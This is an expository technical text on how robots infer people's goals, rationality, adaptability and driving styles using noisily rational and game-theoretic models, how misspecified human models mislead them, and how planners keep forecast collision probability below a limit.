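In a pilot study with 30 people, the robot assumed that people respond only to its latest action. In 23% of the samples, the person and the robot kept switching directions at the same moment, like two pedestrians who both step aside the same way. When the person returned to her original choice, that choice matched what the robot had just done, so the robot mistook a stubborn person for an adaptable one. Giving the robot's model of people a memory of three steps fixed this problem.

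Adaptability is harder to estimate when the robot doesn't know the person's goal either. In *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, Nikolaidis, Zhu and colleagues had people use a joystick to steer a robot arm towards one of two bottles. Someone might push the joystick forwards to reach either bottle, so that input reveals neither their goal nor their adaptability. The robot keeps a joint belief over goal and adaptability. It also estimates which bottle the person thinks the arm is moving towards, because people can't adapt to a goal they haven't recognised.

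Of the 16 people who worked with this robot, nine switched from the bottle they had first chosen to the one it preferred. Among 17 people whose robot followed their wishes, only two changed goals. Trust in these two robots did not differ significantly, and people trusted both more than a robot that always overrode them.

In simulations, though, the robot sometimes found out that a user was stubborn only when the arm had almost reached the wrong bottle. That delay is harmless with bottles, but in a corridor a disagreement means that the person and the robot are heading for the same space, so the robot has to decide after only a few disagreements.

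### Drivers who respond to each other

In traffic, what a driver does depends on what she thinks of the other car and on what she expects it to do. Psychologists use social value orientation to describe how much weight a person gives to other people's outcomes. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, express it as an angle φ and define the driver's utility as

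$$\cos(\varphi)\, r_{\text{own}} + \sin(\varphi)\, r_{\text{other}}$$

where the two *r* terms are the rewards to her and to the other driver. An egoistic driver has an angle of 0°, a prosocial one 45° and an altruistic one 90°. A competitive driver, at −45°, gains from the other's loss.

For instance, suppose an oncoming driver could brake to let another car turn in front of her. Braking would lower her reward by one unit and raise the other driver's by two. For an egoistic driver, the utility of braking is −1, so she carries on. For a prosocial driver it is about 0.7, so she brakes. A driver with a social value orientation of about 27° would be indifferent between the two. If braking lowered her own reward by three units instead, the prosocial driver would carry on as well. A robot that underestimates how hard she would have to brake will therefore mistake a prosocial driver for an egoistic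 one.

To estimate the angle, the robot predicts both cars' paths for many candidate angles and compares the predictions with the path the driver actually takes. Each prediction is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither car could do better by changing only its own plan.

Schwarting and colleagues tested this on recordings of 92 merges on a Los Angeles highway. Their baseline treated the other cars as obstacles that stay in their lanes. A model in which the cars respond to each other but every driver is egoistic reduced the mean squared error of the predicted positions by 5%. Using the best single angle for each encounter reduced it by 18%, and letting the angle change during the encounter reduced it by 25%. Because these are squared errors, the typical error in distance fell by less, about 13% in the last case.

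In one of the recorded merges, a driver's estimated angle was egoistic at first, rose as she dropped back to open a gap, and returned to egoistic once the other car was in. Across the dataset, merging drivers also looked more competitive than the others, probably because drivers push harder when they need to change lanes, not because competitive people do most of the merging. The angle, like β, is therefore a useful summary of how someone is driving at the moment but weak evidence about their character.

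A driver may also hold back because of what she expects from the other car. In *Anytime Game-Theoretic Planning with Active Reasoning About Humans’ Latent States*, Tian, Sun and colleagues (2021) sort drivers by depth of reasoning. A level-0 driver treats other cars as static obstacles. A level-1 driver assumes everyone else is at level 0, so she expects nobody to make room and drives cautiously. A level-2 driver assumes everyone else is at level 1, so she expects them to yield and drives aggressively. Two level-1 drivers can wait for each other indefinitely, and two level-2 drivers can collide.

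Within each level, drivers follow the noisily rational model with a β of 0.5, 0.8 or 1, and the robot keeps a joint belief over level and β. Its planner looks eight half-second steps ahead and rejects any action that would raise the forecast chance of collision over the whole plan above 5%. If every action exceeds the limit, it takes the one that exceeds it least. The planner also gives a bonus to plans that should yield information about the driver, and the bonus shrinks as the robot becomes more certain. In a forced merge, this bonus makes the robot's car nudge towards the other lane early and watch how the driver there reacts.

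Tian and colleagues compared this planner with two others in simulation. One was identical except that it had no information bonus, and the other assumed that the human driver would always accommodate the robot. The bonus made merges quicker but had little effect on safety, since more than 95% of runs ended without a collision or a deadlock either way. The planner that assumed accommodation did noticeably worse against aggressive drivers. The simulated drivers followed the same model that the planner used to interpret their behavior, so these results are optimistic.

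The team then had ten people drive against all three planners in a simulator, three times each. The two planners that estimated the driver's level again did better than the one that assumed the driver would accommodate it. The robot classified about 60% of the participants as level 1, and a β of 0.8 fitted most of them best. Like any estimate of β, that value means little outside its own study, and the robot had only three values to choose from.

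People who meet the same robot repeatedly learn what it tends to do, whereas a level-1 driver expects other cars to be aggressive however they behave. *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues, 2026) models drivers who learn this way with two variables. The driver's belief about the robot ranges from 0 (she expects it to assert itself) to 1 (she expects it to yield) and changes slowly over many encounters. Her current strategy, meaning how she weighs getting ahead against avoiding a collision, can change within seconds. A driver who expects the robot to yield tends to adopt a pushier strategy.

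The robot can infer a human driver's strategy from how she drives. But her belief about the robot affects her driving only through that strategy, so the robot can't determine her belief from her actions alone. Mun and colleagues therefore add evidence about what she has seen. For instance, if the robot has recently cut in with a small gap, the software infers that she now expects the robot to be assertive.

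In their experiment, 30 people in a driving simulator each met three versions of the robot, in 20 merges apiece. When the robot was predictable and accommodating, drivers increasingly took advantage of it and blocked its merges. Drivers kept yielding to a version that made itself hard to predict, but they gave it a median trust rating of 2 out of 7, compared with 5 for the accommodating robot. A third version switched between the two approaches based on its recent success and its estimate of what the driver believed. Drivers yielded to it about as much as to the unpredictable robot and gave it a median trust rating of 3.

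The study is stronger evidence that people adapt to a robot than that the robot can infer their beliefs. The researchers had no direct measure of what drivers believed, so they checked the robot's estimates against beliefs they reconstructed afterwards from the recordings. The reconstruction used many of the same assumptions as the robot's software, so close agreement between the two mainly shows that the method is consistent with itself.

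A more direct check is to ask people what they expect. Parekh, Bramblett and colleagues, in *Using High-Level Patterns to Estimate How Humans Predict a Robot will Behave*, showed 22 people short clips of a robot moving and had them predict its next three actions. The researchers had trained two programs to summarise such movements, one by sorting them into a few types and the other by placing them on a continuous scale. Predictions based on the types matched people's answers significantly better than those based on the scale, both on a highway and in a room with obstacles. This suggests that people think in patterns such as "merging left" and don't work out a robot's exact path.

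### Three reasons for slowing down

Two explanations of someone's behaviour are identifiable if the robot can eventually tell them apart by watching. An action that is equally probable under both explanations doesn't change their relative odds, however many times the robot sees it.

Suppose a robot car is waiting to turn left into a side street, in a country that drives on the right. An oncoming driver slows down. She may be courteous and letting the robot go first, distracted and slowing unintentionally, or about to turn right into the same side street. The robot initially considers these three explanations equally likely. Each makes slowing equally probable, so seeing her slow doesn't change its estimates. If the robot turns now, the chance of a collision is zero if she is courteous and 20% otherwise, or about 13% overall.

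The table shows how her next move would change this. The probabilities are invented, and the 20% stays fixed for simplicity.

| What she does next | Probability if courteous | If distracted | If turning | New belief in courteous | Forecast chance of collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps slowing gently | 30% | 30% | 30% | 33% | 13% |
| Stops short of the junction | 60% | 1% | 1% | 97% | 0.6% |
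| Moves to the right of her lane | 5% | 19% | 64% | 6% | 19% |
| Speeds up again | 5% | 50% | 5% | 8% | 18% |

Only the stop brings the risk below a 1% limit. Further gentle slowing adds no information, even over several seconds. Moving right suggests that she is turning, and speeding up suggests that she was distracted. The robot has to wait in either case, so telling the two explanations apart doesn't help it with this manoeuvre.

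The robot's position determines which distinctions matter. If it were following her, it would have to brake whatever her reason. If it were waiting to pull out of a driveway just beyond the side street, it would need to know whether she was turning or distracted, because she wouldn't reach the driveway if she turned.

*Towards the Safety-Relevant Dimension of Driver Behaviour* (2025) uses data from real roundabouts to fit a model in which drivers are in either a neutral or a defensive state. Slowing and turning are both common in the neutral state, which supports the idea that slowing is weak evidence that a driver is being careful around others.

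Courtesy can also look like caution. A prosocial driver brakes because she cares about the robot car's delay, while a level-1 driver brakes because she expects the robot to pull out regardless. The robot's forecasts for the two drivers are the same until it makes clear that it is waiting. The level-1 driver then has a reason to go, while the prosocial driver may keep waiting.

Some situations hide a characteristic completely. In a simulated merge by Schwarting and colleagues, the robot's estimate of the other driver's social value orientation was inaccurate until the cars began to compete for space. It then quickly approached the true value, and drifted away again after the merge. *Cooperative Advisory Residual Policies for Congestion Mitigation* (2024), a paper on drivers who receive speed advice, calls such traits dormant. A driver who habitually goes 5 metres per second faster than advised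 can't show this habit when the traffic ahead leaves no room. While a trait is dormant, the forecast depends on the initial belief the designer gave the robot, so the designer needs to choose that belief as carefully as the model.

### Choosing the variables

The systems above represent people in quite different ways.

| Characteristic | Possible values | Can it change during an encounter? |
|---|---|---|
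| Recipe or destination (Ghose and colleagues) | A fixed list | Yes |
| Danger awareness (Amiri and Hosseinzadeh) | Two | No |
| Adaptability (Nikolaidis and colleagues) | Five | No |
| Social value orientation (Schwarting and colleagues) | Any angle | Yes |
| Depth of reasoning and β (Tian and colleagues) | A few levels, three values of β | No |
| Belief about the robot (Mun and colleagues) | Any number from 0 to 1 | Yes, slowly |

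A robot can apply Bayes' rule exactly when each characteristic has a short list of possible values, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Five characteristics with ten values each make 100,000 combinations for every person in view. For continuous variables, Mun and colleagues use a particle filter, which tracks a limited number of guesses and concentrates them on the values that best fit the evidence. Their filter has 20 guesses about the driver's belief, each with 50 guesses about her strategy.

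A designer who uses discrete types also has to choose how many. *Markov Regime-Switching Intelligent Driver Model for Interpretable Car-Following Behavior* (2025) models drivers who switch between styles of following the car ahead, first with two styles and then with five. Five styles describe the recorded driving in more detail, but a robot that has only a few seconds to classify someone may do better with two, because similar styles take longer to tell apart.

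If a robot treats a characteristic as fixed, old evidence makes it slow to notice a change, just as it does with a fixed β. Suppose a pedestrian avoids the robot for three informative steps and then looks down at her phone. In the model with the awareness variable, she has to ignore the robot for three informative steps before the odds that she is aware of it return to even. At two updates per second, that takes 1.5 seconds, long enough for her to walk 1.5 metres. The model should therefore allow awareness to change within an encounter, but it can reasonably keep a habit such as adaptability fixed for a few minutes.

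Designers can also have a program find the variables in recorded behaviour. The program may pick up patterns that nobody thought to include, but what it finds depends heavily on the labels it trains on. In *Learning Latent Traits for Simulated Cooperative Driving Tasks* (2022), a program trained with labels that identified only the driver could separate very distracted drivers from the rest. Labels that gave each driver's true preferences produced clearer groups, but the program still couldn't distinguish confident from unconfident drivers among those who were rarely distracted. The researchers suspect that their driving scenario gave those drivers no occasion to behave differently.

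A learned variable also has no name. If a program puts a pedestrian in its third group, the robot can use that group's typical movements as a forecast, but an engineer can't easily check whether people in the group haven't seen the robot or are in a hurry. With a hand-built awareness variable, she can ask someone to walk past the robot while looking at a phone, then check whether the robot's estimate is right.

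## How a wrong model of the person misleads the robot

To infer someone's destination, awareness or courtesy, a robot needs a model of how each of these affects their actions. If the model is wrong, watching them for longer may only make the robot more certain of the wrong answer. Roboticists call a model misspecified when no setting of its parameters matches how the person behaves.

The noisily rational model allows for mistakes, but it assumes they are random, independent of one another and less likely the more serious they are. It also relies on the designer's lists of goals and actions. All of these assumptions can fail. Most experiments that show how they fail come from research on robots that learn what people want, such as how a robot arm should carry a cup, and none of those experiments involved a pedestrian in a robot's path.

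### When most people choose the worse option

In the noisily rational model, a better action is always at least as probable as a worse one. If most people choose the worse action, no value of β can reproduce their behavior.

Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, found that the noisily rational model can mispredict people's choices when outcomes are uncertain. In one task, a person and a robot arm stack five cups into a tower. A stable tower always stands and earns 20 points. An unstable tower takes less work and earns 105 points if it stands, but it collapses 80% of the time, so it is worth 21 points on average. The model therefore predicts that people will choose the unstable tower at least half the time. In preliminary studies, according to the Stanford AI Lab, people preferred the stable tower 84% of the time.

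Kwon and colleagues replaced the average number of points with a value from cumulative prospect theory, an account of risky choices from behavioural economics. It transforms the reward *R* and the probability *p* of each outcome:

$$v(R) = \begin{cases} R^{a} & \text{if } R \ge 0 \\ -\lambda(-R)^{c} & \text{if } R < 0 \end{cases} \qquad\qquad w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\left(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}}$$

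When the exponents *a* and *c* are below 1, doubling a reward or a loss less than doubles how much it matters to the person. A λ above 1 makes losses matter more than gains. When γ is below 1, people give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. With γ at 0.6, a 5% chance counts as 13%, so a 5% risk of a $500 fine feels like a cost of $67 instead of $25.

The robot multiplies each transformed reward by its transformed probability and adds up the results. It uses the total as the action's value in the noisily rational formula. For the towers, suppose *a* is 0.5 and people judge the probabilities correctly. The certain 20 points are then worth about 4.5, and a 20% chance of 105 points is worth about 2. With β at 0.7, the model predicts that a person will choose the stable tower with a probability of about 85%.

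In a second task, Kwon and colleagues asked 30 people online to imagine returning a rental car and approaching a yellow light. Stopping meant a late fee, and running a red light meant a $500 ticket. Most people chose to stop, whether the light had a 95% or a 5% chance of turning red. At 95%, both models matched the answers equally well. At 5%, accelerating was the better choice on average, and only the risk-aware model matched people's preference for stopping. When the researchers set the expected rewards far apart, people picked the better option in 93% of trials, so the bias matters mostly when the expected rewards are close.

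These comparisons give the risk-aware model an advantage, because the researchers scored both models on the same choices they had used to fit them. With only two options, a model with several adjustable numbers can reproduce almost any split. A test with ten people and a real robot arm is more convincing. The participants built the stable tower in 75% of trials, and the robot that assumed noisy rationality kept reaching for the wrong cup and getting in their way. With the risk-aware robot, people finished sooner and the arm travelled a shorter distance. Kwon and colleagues treated that distance as an indicator of safety, since the arm travelled farther whenever it interfered with someone, but they did not count collisions.

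In both tasks, people were more cautious than the noisily rational model predicted. That error mostly wastes time, but it is more dangerous for a robot to underestimate how much risk a person will take. If a light is 95% likely to turn red and a driver speeds up anyway, a robot car that predicts she will stop may turn across her path. Kwon and colleagues tested that case only with simulated drivers, and again only the risk-aware model could match the behaviour. The robot also needs information about the rewards and probabilities the person faces, and a car at a junction rarely has information about how late another driver is.

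Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with sources of bias other than risk, including optimism, an illusion of control and short-sightedness, and measured how well a robot learned what they wanted. In one grid world, a person who plans at most four steps ahead walks to a nearby reward because she never considers a larger one further away. A robot that assumes noisy rationality infers that the near reward is worth almost as much to her as the far one. Across their simulations, such mistakes could leave the robot with worse estimates than it started with.

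The robot did not need a perfect model to avoid this. In many cases, knowing the type of bias but not its strength was enough to do better than assuming noisy rationality. A bias can even help the robot infer a person's preferences if the robot models it correctly. In a simulated merge with four possible sets of preferences, drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever their preferences, so the robot learned almost nothing from watching them. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead would leave the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. A robot that knew they were short-sighted could narrow the four possibilities to about two.

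A robot can misjudge what a person wants and still predict well where she will go next, so it is unclear how much such mistakes would impair collision avoidance.

### Nine paths to the left and one to the right

A person is about to walk around a pillar and is probably just choosing between left and right. The robot's model instead treats this as a choice among ten equally good paths, with nine almost identical ones on the left and one on the right. It gives each path a probability of 10%, so it predicts a 90% chance that she will go left. Changing β doesn't change this prediction, because all ten paths have the same value.

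This can make a robot unsafe. With 199 near-copies on the left instead of nine, the model gives the right-hand path a probability of 0.5%. A robot with a 1% limit on collision probability could then drive through the right-hand gap, even if half the people it meets go that way. A planner that divides the floor into small squares can easily generate this many near-copies, especially when one gap is wider than the other. A model that scores single steps has a similar problem if more of its listed directions lead to one side.

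Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, correct for this by dividing each path's weight by its total similarity to all the paths in the model, including itself:

$$P(\xi) \propto \frac{e^{\beta Q(\xi)}}{\sum_{\xi'} s(\xi, \xi')}$$

Here ξ is a path, *Q* is its value, and *s* measures how similar two paths are. If *s* is 1 for identical paths and 0 for completely different ones, the model divides the weight of each of nine identical left-hand paths by nine, so together they count as one path and the prediction returns to 50% for each side. If every pair of left-hand paths has a similarity of 0.5, the model divides each weight by five and gives left a 64% probability. The designer therefore has to decide which features make two paths similar, although the method can automatically set how quickly similarity falls off.

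To test the correction, Bobu and colleagues had people choose a route around an obstacle on a screen. Among those who saw one good route on each side, 47.5% chose the left. Another 37 people saw the same left-hand route and three similar ones on the right, and 41% chose the left. The noisily rational model had predicted 23%, and the corrected model 47.5%. The observed 41% differed significantly from the first prediction but not from the second, though with so few people, the true share could be from about 25% to 56%. People also favoured one of the three right-hand routes over the other two, which neither model predicted.

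The researchers also had 12 people guide a real robot arm that carried a mug. To learn from a movement, the robot compares it with a sample of alternatives, and different samples can lead to different conclusions. When people kept the mug away from a laptop, the corrected model drew more consistent conclusions from a single demonstration than the noisily rational model did with samples of 10, 30 or 100 alternatives. With 300 or more, the two were equally consistent. When the researchers pooled all 12 people's demonstrations, the noisily rational model was more consistent. Consistent conclusions can still be wrong, and nobody knew these people's exact preferences to check them against. But a robot that has seen only a few steps from one passer-by is closer to the single-demonstration case, where the correction improved consistency with small samples.

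### Goals and options missing from the robot's list

A low β widened the forecast at the coffee spill, and it can also be a sign that a robot doesn't understand what someone wants. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020), 12 people guided a robot arm that carried a cup of coffee. The robot considered mixtures of three aims: moving efficiently, keeping the cup near the table and keeping it away from a laptop. It kept a joint belief over the mixture and β, with all mixtures scaled to the same size so that their β values were comparable.

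When people tried to keep the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations led the robot to the right aim with a high β. When they tried to keep it away from their own bodies, an aim missing from the robot's list, every mixture of the listed aims explained their movements poorly, and the robot's belief spread over all the mixtures at the lowest values of β. When a person is merely clumsy, one aim still stands out, but with a lower β than usual.

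Bobu and colleagues suggest that the robot should signal a problem if the most probable β is below a threshold under every hypothesis. A robot working with someone can then stop and ask what she wants, while one passing her in a corridor can only widen its forecast. In another study, 12 people pushed the robot arm to correct its movements. When they corrected a feature the robot had no representation of, a version that estimated β learned fewer wrong lessons than one with a fixed β. The two versions did equally well when the robot did represent the feature.

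The warning fails if an aim on the list happens to fit the person's movements. When people started from a different position, some of the movements that kept the cup away from their bodies also kept it away from the laptop, and the robot became confident that the laptop was the reason. A walker who heads between two modelled goals can mislead a robot in a similar way. False alarms also occur. The mathematically best way to keep the cup near the table is to lower it immediately, but most people lowered it gradually, so a single demonstration looked noisy.

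A robot can also be wrong about which options the person was choosing from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because she didn't notice a cheaper one. A robot that assumes she saw both concludes that she likes flashy packaging and paying more.

A robot can also misjudge where a person is going when it lacks information that she has. Suppose she stands in a corridor that forms a 20-metre loop, with the kitchen 5 metres to her left and the laboratory 5 metres to her right. The long way to either room is 15 metres. She knows that a door on the left is locked, but the robot's model does not include this. If the robot started with even odds and uses a β of 1 per metre (a higher β means it expects people to choose the shorter route more reliably), then when she turns right it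 becomes more than 99.99% sure that she is going to the laboratory. The correct probability is still 50%, because she has to turn right to reach either room. A joint belief over the destination and β values of 0.1, 1 and 10 lowers the robot's confidence to 91%, which is still far too high. If it plans to cross the corridor just beyond the laboratory, it will badly underestimate the chance of meeting her.

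Freedman and colleagues simulated many errors in a robot's list of a person's options, using grid worlds with patches of lava. The robot tended to be overconfident when its list left out some of the person's options but included the best one. It tended to be underconfident when its list included all of the person's options and some the person didn't have. The robot did worst when its list both left out real options and included extra ones, and the best option was one the person didn't have. Its average loss was then about nine times as high as when its list also contained all the person's real options.

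In one of these cases, the simulated person had only two routes, both bad, and took the one with slightly less lava. Her route was the longest on the robot's list and had the most lava, so the robot inferred that she wanted to walk a long way through lava.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers err towards a long list of options. That seems reasonable on average, but the robot at the locked door went wrong by including a route the person couldn't take. Adding options also makes the path-counting problem worse unless the model corrects for similarity. The advice comes from simulations of how well robots learn objectives, mostly with randomly generated lists, so it is weak evidence about how to forecast people's movements.

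### One decision counted several times

In the example with the door and the window, the robot treated each of the walker's four steps towards the door as separate evidence, which lowered its forecast chance of a collision in the gap to 0.6%. But people rarely choose a new direction with each step. If the walker chose a direction once and kept to it, the four steps provide no more evidence than one. The odds that the walker is heading for the door are then three to one, and the chance of a collision is 12.5%, about 20 times the robot's forecast.

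Allowing for changes of goal gives some protection, because it kept the forecast at 1.3% or more, which was enough to keep the drone out of the gap. But 1.3% is only about a tenth of 12.5%, so a drone with a looser limit would enter the gap.

People also tend to depart from the best action in the same way repeatedly. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) describes someone who has taken a slightly longer route to work four days in a row. A noisily rational model with a fixed β still predicts the shortest route on the fifth day, because its prediction doesn't depend on her earlier choices. If the robot estimated β from these choices, it would become less sure of the shortest route, but it still wouldn't predict her usual one.

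One solution is to assign probabilities to policies instead of to separate actions. A policy is a rule for what to do in every situation. Each policy π starts with a probability proportional to exp(β*J*(π)), where *J* is its average total reward. When the robot sees the commuter take the longer route, policies that include this route become more probable, and the forecast moves towards her habits. There are too many policies to list, so a neural network generates them from random numbers.

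Laidlaw and Dragan tested this on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook together. In all three kitchens, the standard noisily rational model predicted players' actions no better than chance. The new model did nearly as well as one trained on recordings of other players, although it learned about each player only from the current game, which lasted less than three minutes. The new model needed to know what the players were trying to achieve, which is obvious in a cooking game but not when people are walking down a corridor.

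The researchers also trained simulated cooks to work with partners generated by each model. The cooks trained with the new model did better, but giving them a memory of their partner's actions made little difference. The benefit may therefore have come more from practising with varied partners than from adapting to one person's habits.

A robot can also misread a person's actions if it treats connected actions as separate. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which two robot arms carry a bag of groceries and a person can push only one arm at a time. When she pushes one arm away from an obstacle, it moves closer to the other arm and squeezes the bag. A robot that considers this push alone concludes that she wants the bag squeezed. Li and colleagues found that people conveyed what they wanted better when the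 robot scored the whole sequence of corrections together than when it treated each push separately.

Neither study measured how overconfident a robot becomes about a pedestrian's destination. The factor of 20 is therefore an extreme case, in which all four steps follow from one decision, and the usual error is probably smaller.

### Setting β too high or too low

A robot is too confident in its forecast if it overestimates β and not confident enough if it underestimates β. In the four-direction example, a drone with a 1% collision limit might plan to move into the space on the walker's right just as she takes her next step.

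| Her actual β | β the drone assumes | Forecast chance of collision | Actual chance | What the drone does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.003% | 19% | Moves in |
| 10 | 1 | 19% | 0.003% | Waits |

If the drone overestimates β, it hits her about one time in five. If it underestimates β, it takes longer, and with several people around it may not move at all. Fisac and colleagues saw both the danger and the delay in their simulation of the spill.

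Overestimating a person's rationality is the dangerous error, and it may also be the more common one. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, observes that simple algorithms often make this error when people and machines work together. Lerner proposes letting the rationality parameter β vary with the state, so that a robot could, for example, expect less regular movement beside a coffee machine than in an empty corridor.

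There is little evidence from collision avoidance for erring towards a low β, though it is the obvious response. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, Chan and colleagues, Freedman and colleagues, and Li and colleagues measured how well robots learned objectives. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues measured this too, along with people's choices of route on a screen. None of these studies counted collisions or near-misses, so the argument for a low β rests mainly on the simulation by Fisac and colleagues and on arithmetic like that in the table.

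Assuming a low β can also be unsafe, because it spreads the forecast out and leaves less probability in any one place, including where the person will actually be. For example, a walker with a β of 10 and a distant goal straight ahead will almost certainly take her next ten steps straight toward it. A robot that assumes a β of 1 gives each straight step a probability of about 53%, and ten in a row only about 0.2%. That is below the 1% limit, so the robot may plan to cross her path ten steps ahead just as she gets there.

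The forecast rises as she approaches and passes 1% when she is seven steps away, so a robot that replans can still stop if it brakes quickly enough. A robot that estimates β would usually detect the mistake earlier, because each step she takes straight ahead makes a β of 1 less probable. A robot with a fixed low β keeps well clear of the space beside a person but does too little to avoid the space far ahead of her.

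### Whether the psychology has to be right

A roboticist could reply that a wrong psychological model is acceptable if its forecasts are reliable. The drone has to predict where the walker will be, not why she goes there. If she enters the gap 5% of the time when the forecast gives a 5% chance, the forecast is good enough to plan with, even though people don't choose paths by calculating exponentials. Designers who treat β as model confidence already accept that the model may be wrong about her reasons, and they can check its forecasts against recorded behaviour.

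This is a good reply for a robot that only needs to forecast the next second or two in familiar conditions, but it is weaker when conditions change. Laidlaw and Dragan point out that models trained to imitate recorded behaviour may not transfer to a new environment, while models based on what people want tend to transfer more easily. For example, a model whose forecasts were reliable for the wrong reasons can fail after someone moves the furniture.

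Good predictions are less reassuring when the robot first infers a hidden state, such as where a person is heading, and then bases its forecast on it, because a model can predict actions well and still be bad at inferring their causes. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) proves this with a small numerical example that also works for walkers. Of three people going to a door, two step left and one steps forward. Of six people going to a window, two step forward and four step right. Model A matches these proportions exactly. Model B wrongly has two-thirds of the window group stepping forward and one-third stepping right, so it predicts people's steps less well.

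The robot starts with even odds that a person is going to the door or the window, then sees the person step forward. With model A the odds stay even, while with model B the robot gives the window a probability of two-thirds. Model B's answer is correct, because two of the three people who stepped forward were going to the window. Its error happens to cancel the error in the robot's starting belief.

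Milli and Dragan found a similar gap in data from 60 people who had moved through a grid of coloured tiles, some of which lost them points. A robot had to infer which colours were dangerous. Some participants knew that a learner would see their moves, so they might choose moves that showed which tiles were safe. Even with these participants, a robot that assumed they were teaching did no better than one that assumed they were simply playing. A blend of the two assumptions predicted their moves far better than either alone, but it did not improve the robot's inferences. This experiment, too, measured how well a robot learned objectives.

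Two models of a person walking down a corridor can forecast her next three steps equally well but predict different destinations. Their forecasts would differ only at the next junction, where the routes split. A designer who depends on reliable forecasts therefore has to test them as far ahead as the robot plans, and at the places where people turn.

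## Plans that keep the forecast chance of collision below a limit

A robot that has estimated a person's goal and β still has to decide which of its own paths are safe enough. Fisac and colleagues had their drone forecast where the person might be at each future moment and reject any path with more than a 1% chance of collision at any one moment. The drone can run this check many times a second, but because the limit applies to each moment separately, the total risk over a path that passes can still exceed 1%.

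### From a belief to a probability map

The computer starts by picking one combination of goal and β from the robot's list and treating it as true. The noisily rational model gives the probability of each step the person could take, and the walking model gives the position that each step leads to. The computer then repeats the calculation from every position she might have reached, which gives a probability for each square of the floor after one step, two steps and so on:

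$$P_{t+1}(x' \mid \beta, \theta) = \sum_{x,\,u\,:\; x \to x'} P(u \mid x;\, \beta, \theta)\; P_t(x \mid \beta, \theta)$$

The sum covers every position *x* and action *u* that would bring her to *x′*. Once the computer has done this for all the combinations, it averages the results, weighted by the robot's belief *b*:

$$P_t(x) = \sum_{\beta,\,\theta} b(\beta, \theta)\; P_t(x \mid \beta, \theta)$$

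The robot now has a separate probability map for each future moment.

For example, suppose the four-direction walker stands on a floor of 1-metre squares with her goal straight ahead, and the robot considers only β = 1 and β = 10. If the action values stay fixed as before, the robot's forecast of her position after two steps depends on its belief about β as follows.

| Her position after two steps | 96% belief in β = 10 | 50% belief in β = 10 |
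|---|---|---|
| Two squares ahead | 97% | 65% |
| One ahead and one to the left (same for right) | 0.8% | 10% |
| Back where she started | 0.6% | 8% |
| Two to the left (same for right) | 0.1% | 1.8% |
| One back and one to the left (same for right) | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| Two back | 0.02% | 0.3% |

Suppose a collision means that the drone and the walker are in the same square. If the drone assigns a 96% probability to β = 10, a 1% limit on the chance of collision rules out only the square two steps ahead of her. If its belief is evenly split, the limit rules out eight of the nine squares she could be in, leaving only the one two steps behind her. The drone therefore needs no separate rule for keeping its distance from unpredictable people, because the limit rules out more squares when its estimate of β is lower.

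The computer has to forecast the walker's whole path under each value of β and then average the forecasts. If its belief is evenly split between the two values, she has about a 50% chance of taking ten straight steps in a row, because someone with a β of 10 would almost certainly do so. If the computer instead averaged over β separately at each step, each straight step would have a probability of 77% and ten in a row only 8%, which would badly understate her chance of staying on the line.

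The drone's planner builds a tree of possible positions, each with a time. For each position, it uses the map for that time to add up the probability over the area where the person would be too close. If the total exceeds 1%, the planner drops that position and every path through it.

### A margin for the robot's own errors

The map covers only the person's movements, but the drone can also stray from its plan, because the planner treats it as a simple point and ignores gusts of wind. Many designers guess how large a safety margin to add. *FaSTrack* (Herbert, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced a way to calculate the margin, and demonstrated it on a quadcopter model with ten state variables that followed a path planned using only three.

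FaSTrack treats the problem as a chase in which the real drone follows the planner's simple point. The calculation assumes that the point moves in the way that is hardest to follow and that the wind, up to a set strength, always pushes in the worst direction. The tracking error bound is the largest gap that can open under these assumptions when the drone steers as well as possible. The computer calculates this bound before the flight, without a map of the room, and stores the best steering response for each gap. During the flight, the drone can use any controller while it is well inside the bound, but it must switch to the stored response near the edge.

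Sometimes the drone cannot keep up with the point, and the gap between them can keep growing. In a longer paper, also called *FaSTrack*, Chen, Herbert and colleagues (2021) extended the method to such cases with a bound on the gap that grows over time by a known amount.

Fisac and colleagues combined this bound with the probability maps. The person's keep-out area was a square 30 centimetres wide. If the bound were a box 20 centimetres wide, the planner would add up the forecast probabilities over a square 50 centimetres wide. That square has nearly three times the area, so the forecast chance of collision would also nearly triple where the map is fairly even.

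The combined certificate guarantees that the chance of a collision at any single moment is no higher than the probability the map assigns to the enlarged area at that moment. The guarantee covers the drone's worst-case behavior as long as the detailed flight model is accurate and the wind stays within its assumed strength, but it also depends on the accuracy of the forecast for the person. The robot also has to measure both positions accurately. Fisac and colleagues used a motion-capture system that took about 235 measurements a second, which a hospital corridor is unlikely to have.

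### The risk of a whole path

Fisac and colleagues began with a stricter aim, which was to keep the chance of a collision at any time during the plan below 1%. To calculate that chance exactly, the computer would have to consider every route the person might take, which was too slow. They therefore used the riskiest single moment as an estimate for the whole path:

$$P(\text{collision during the plan}) \approx \max_t\, P(\text{collision at time } t)$$

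The true chance of collision is never lower than this estimate and is usually higher. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate "will err on the side of optimism".

Suppose a plan has three risky moments, each with a 0.8% chance of collision. The planner accepts it because no moment exceeds the 1% limit. If the three risks are independent, the chance of at least one collision is about 2.4%. If they all come from the same possibility, such as the person stopping in a doorway while the drone hovers there, the chance is 0.8%, because the same futures lead to a collision at all three moments. The planner cannot distinguish these cases from the maps alone, because each map gives the probabilities of the person's position at one moment, without the path that led there.

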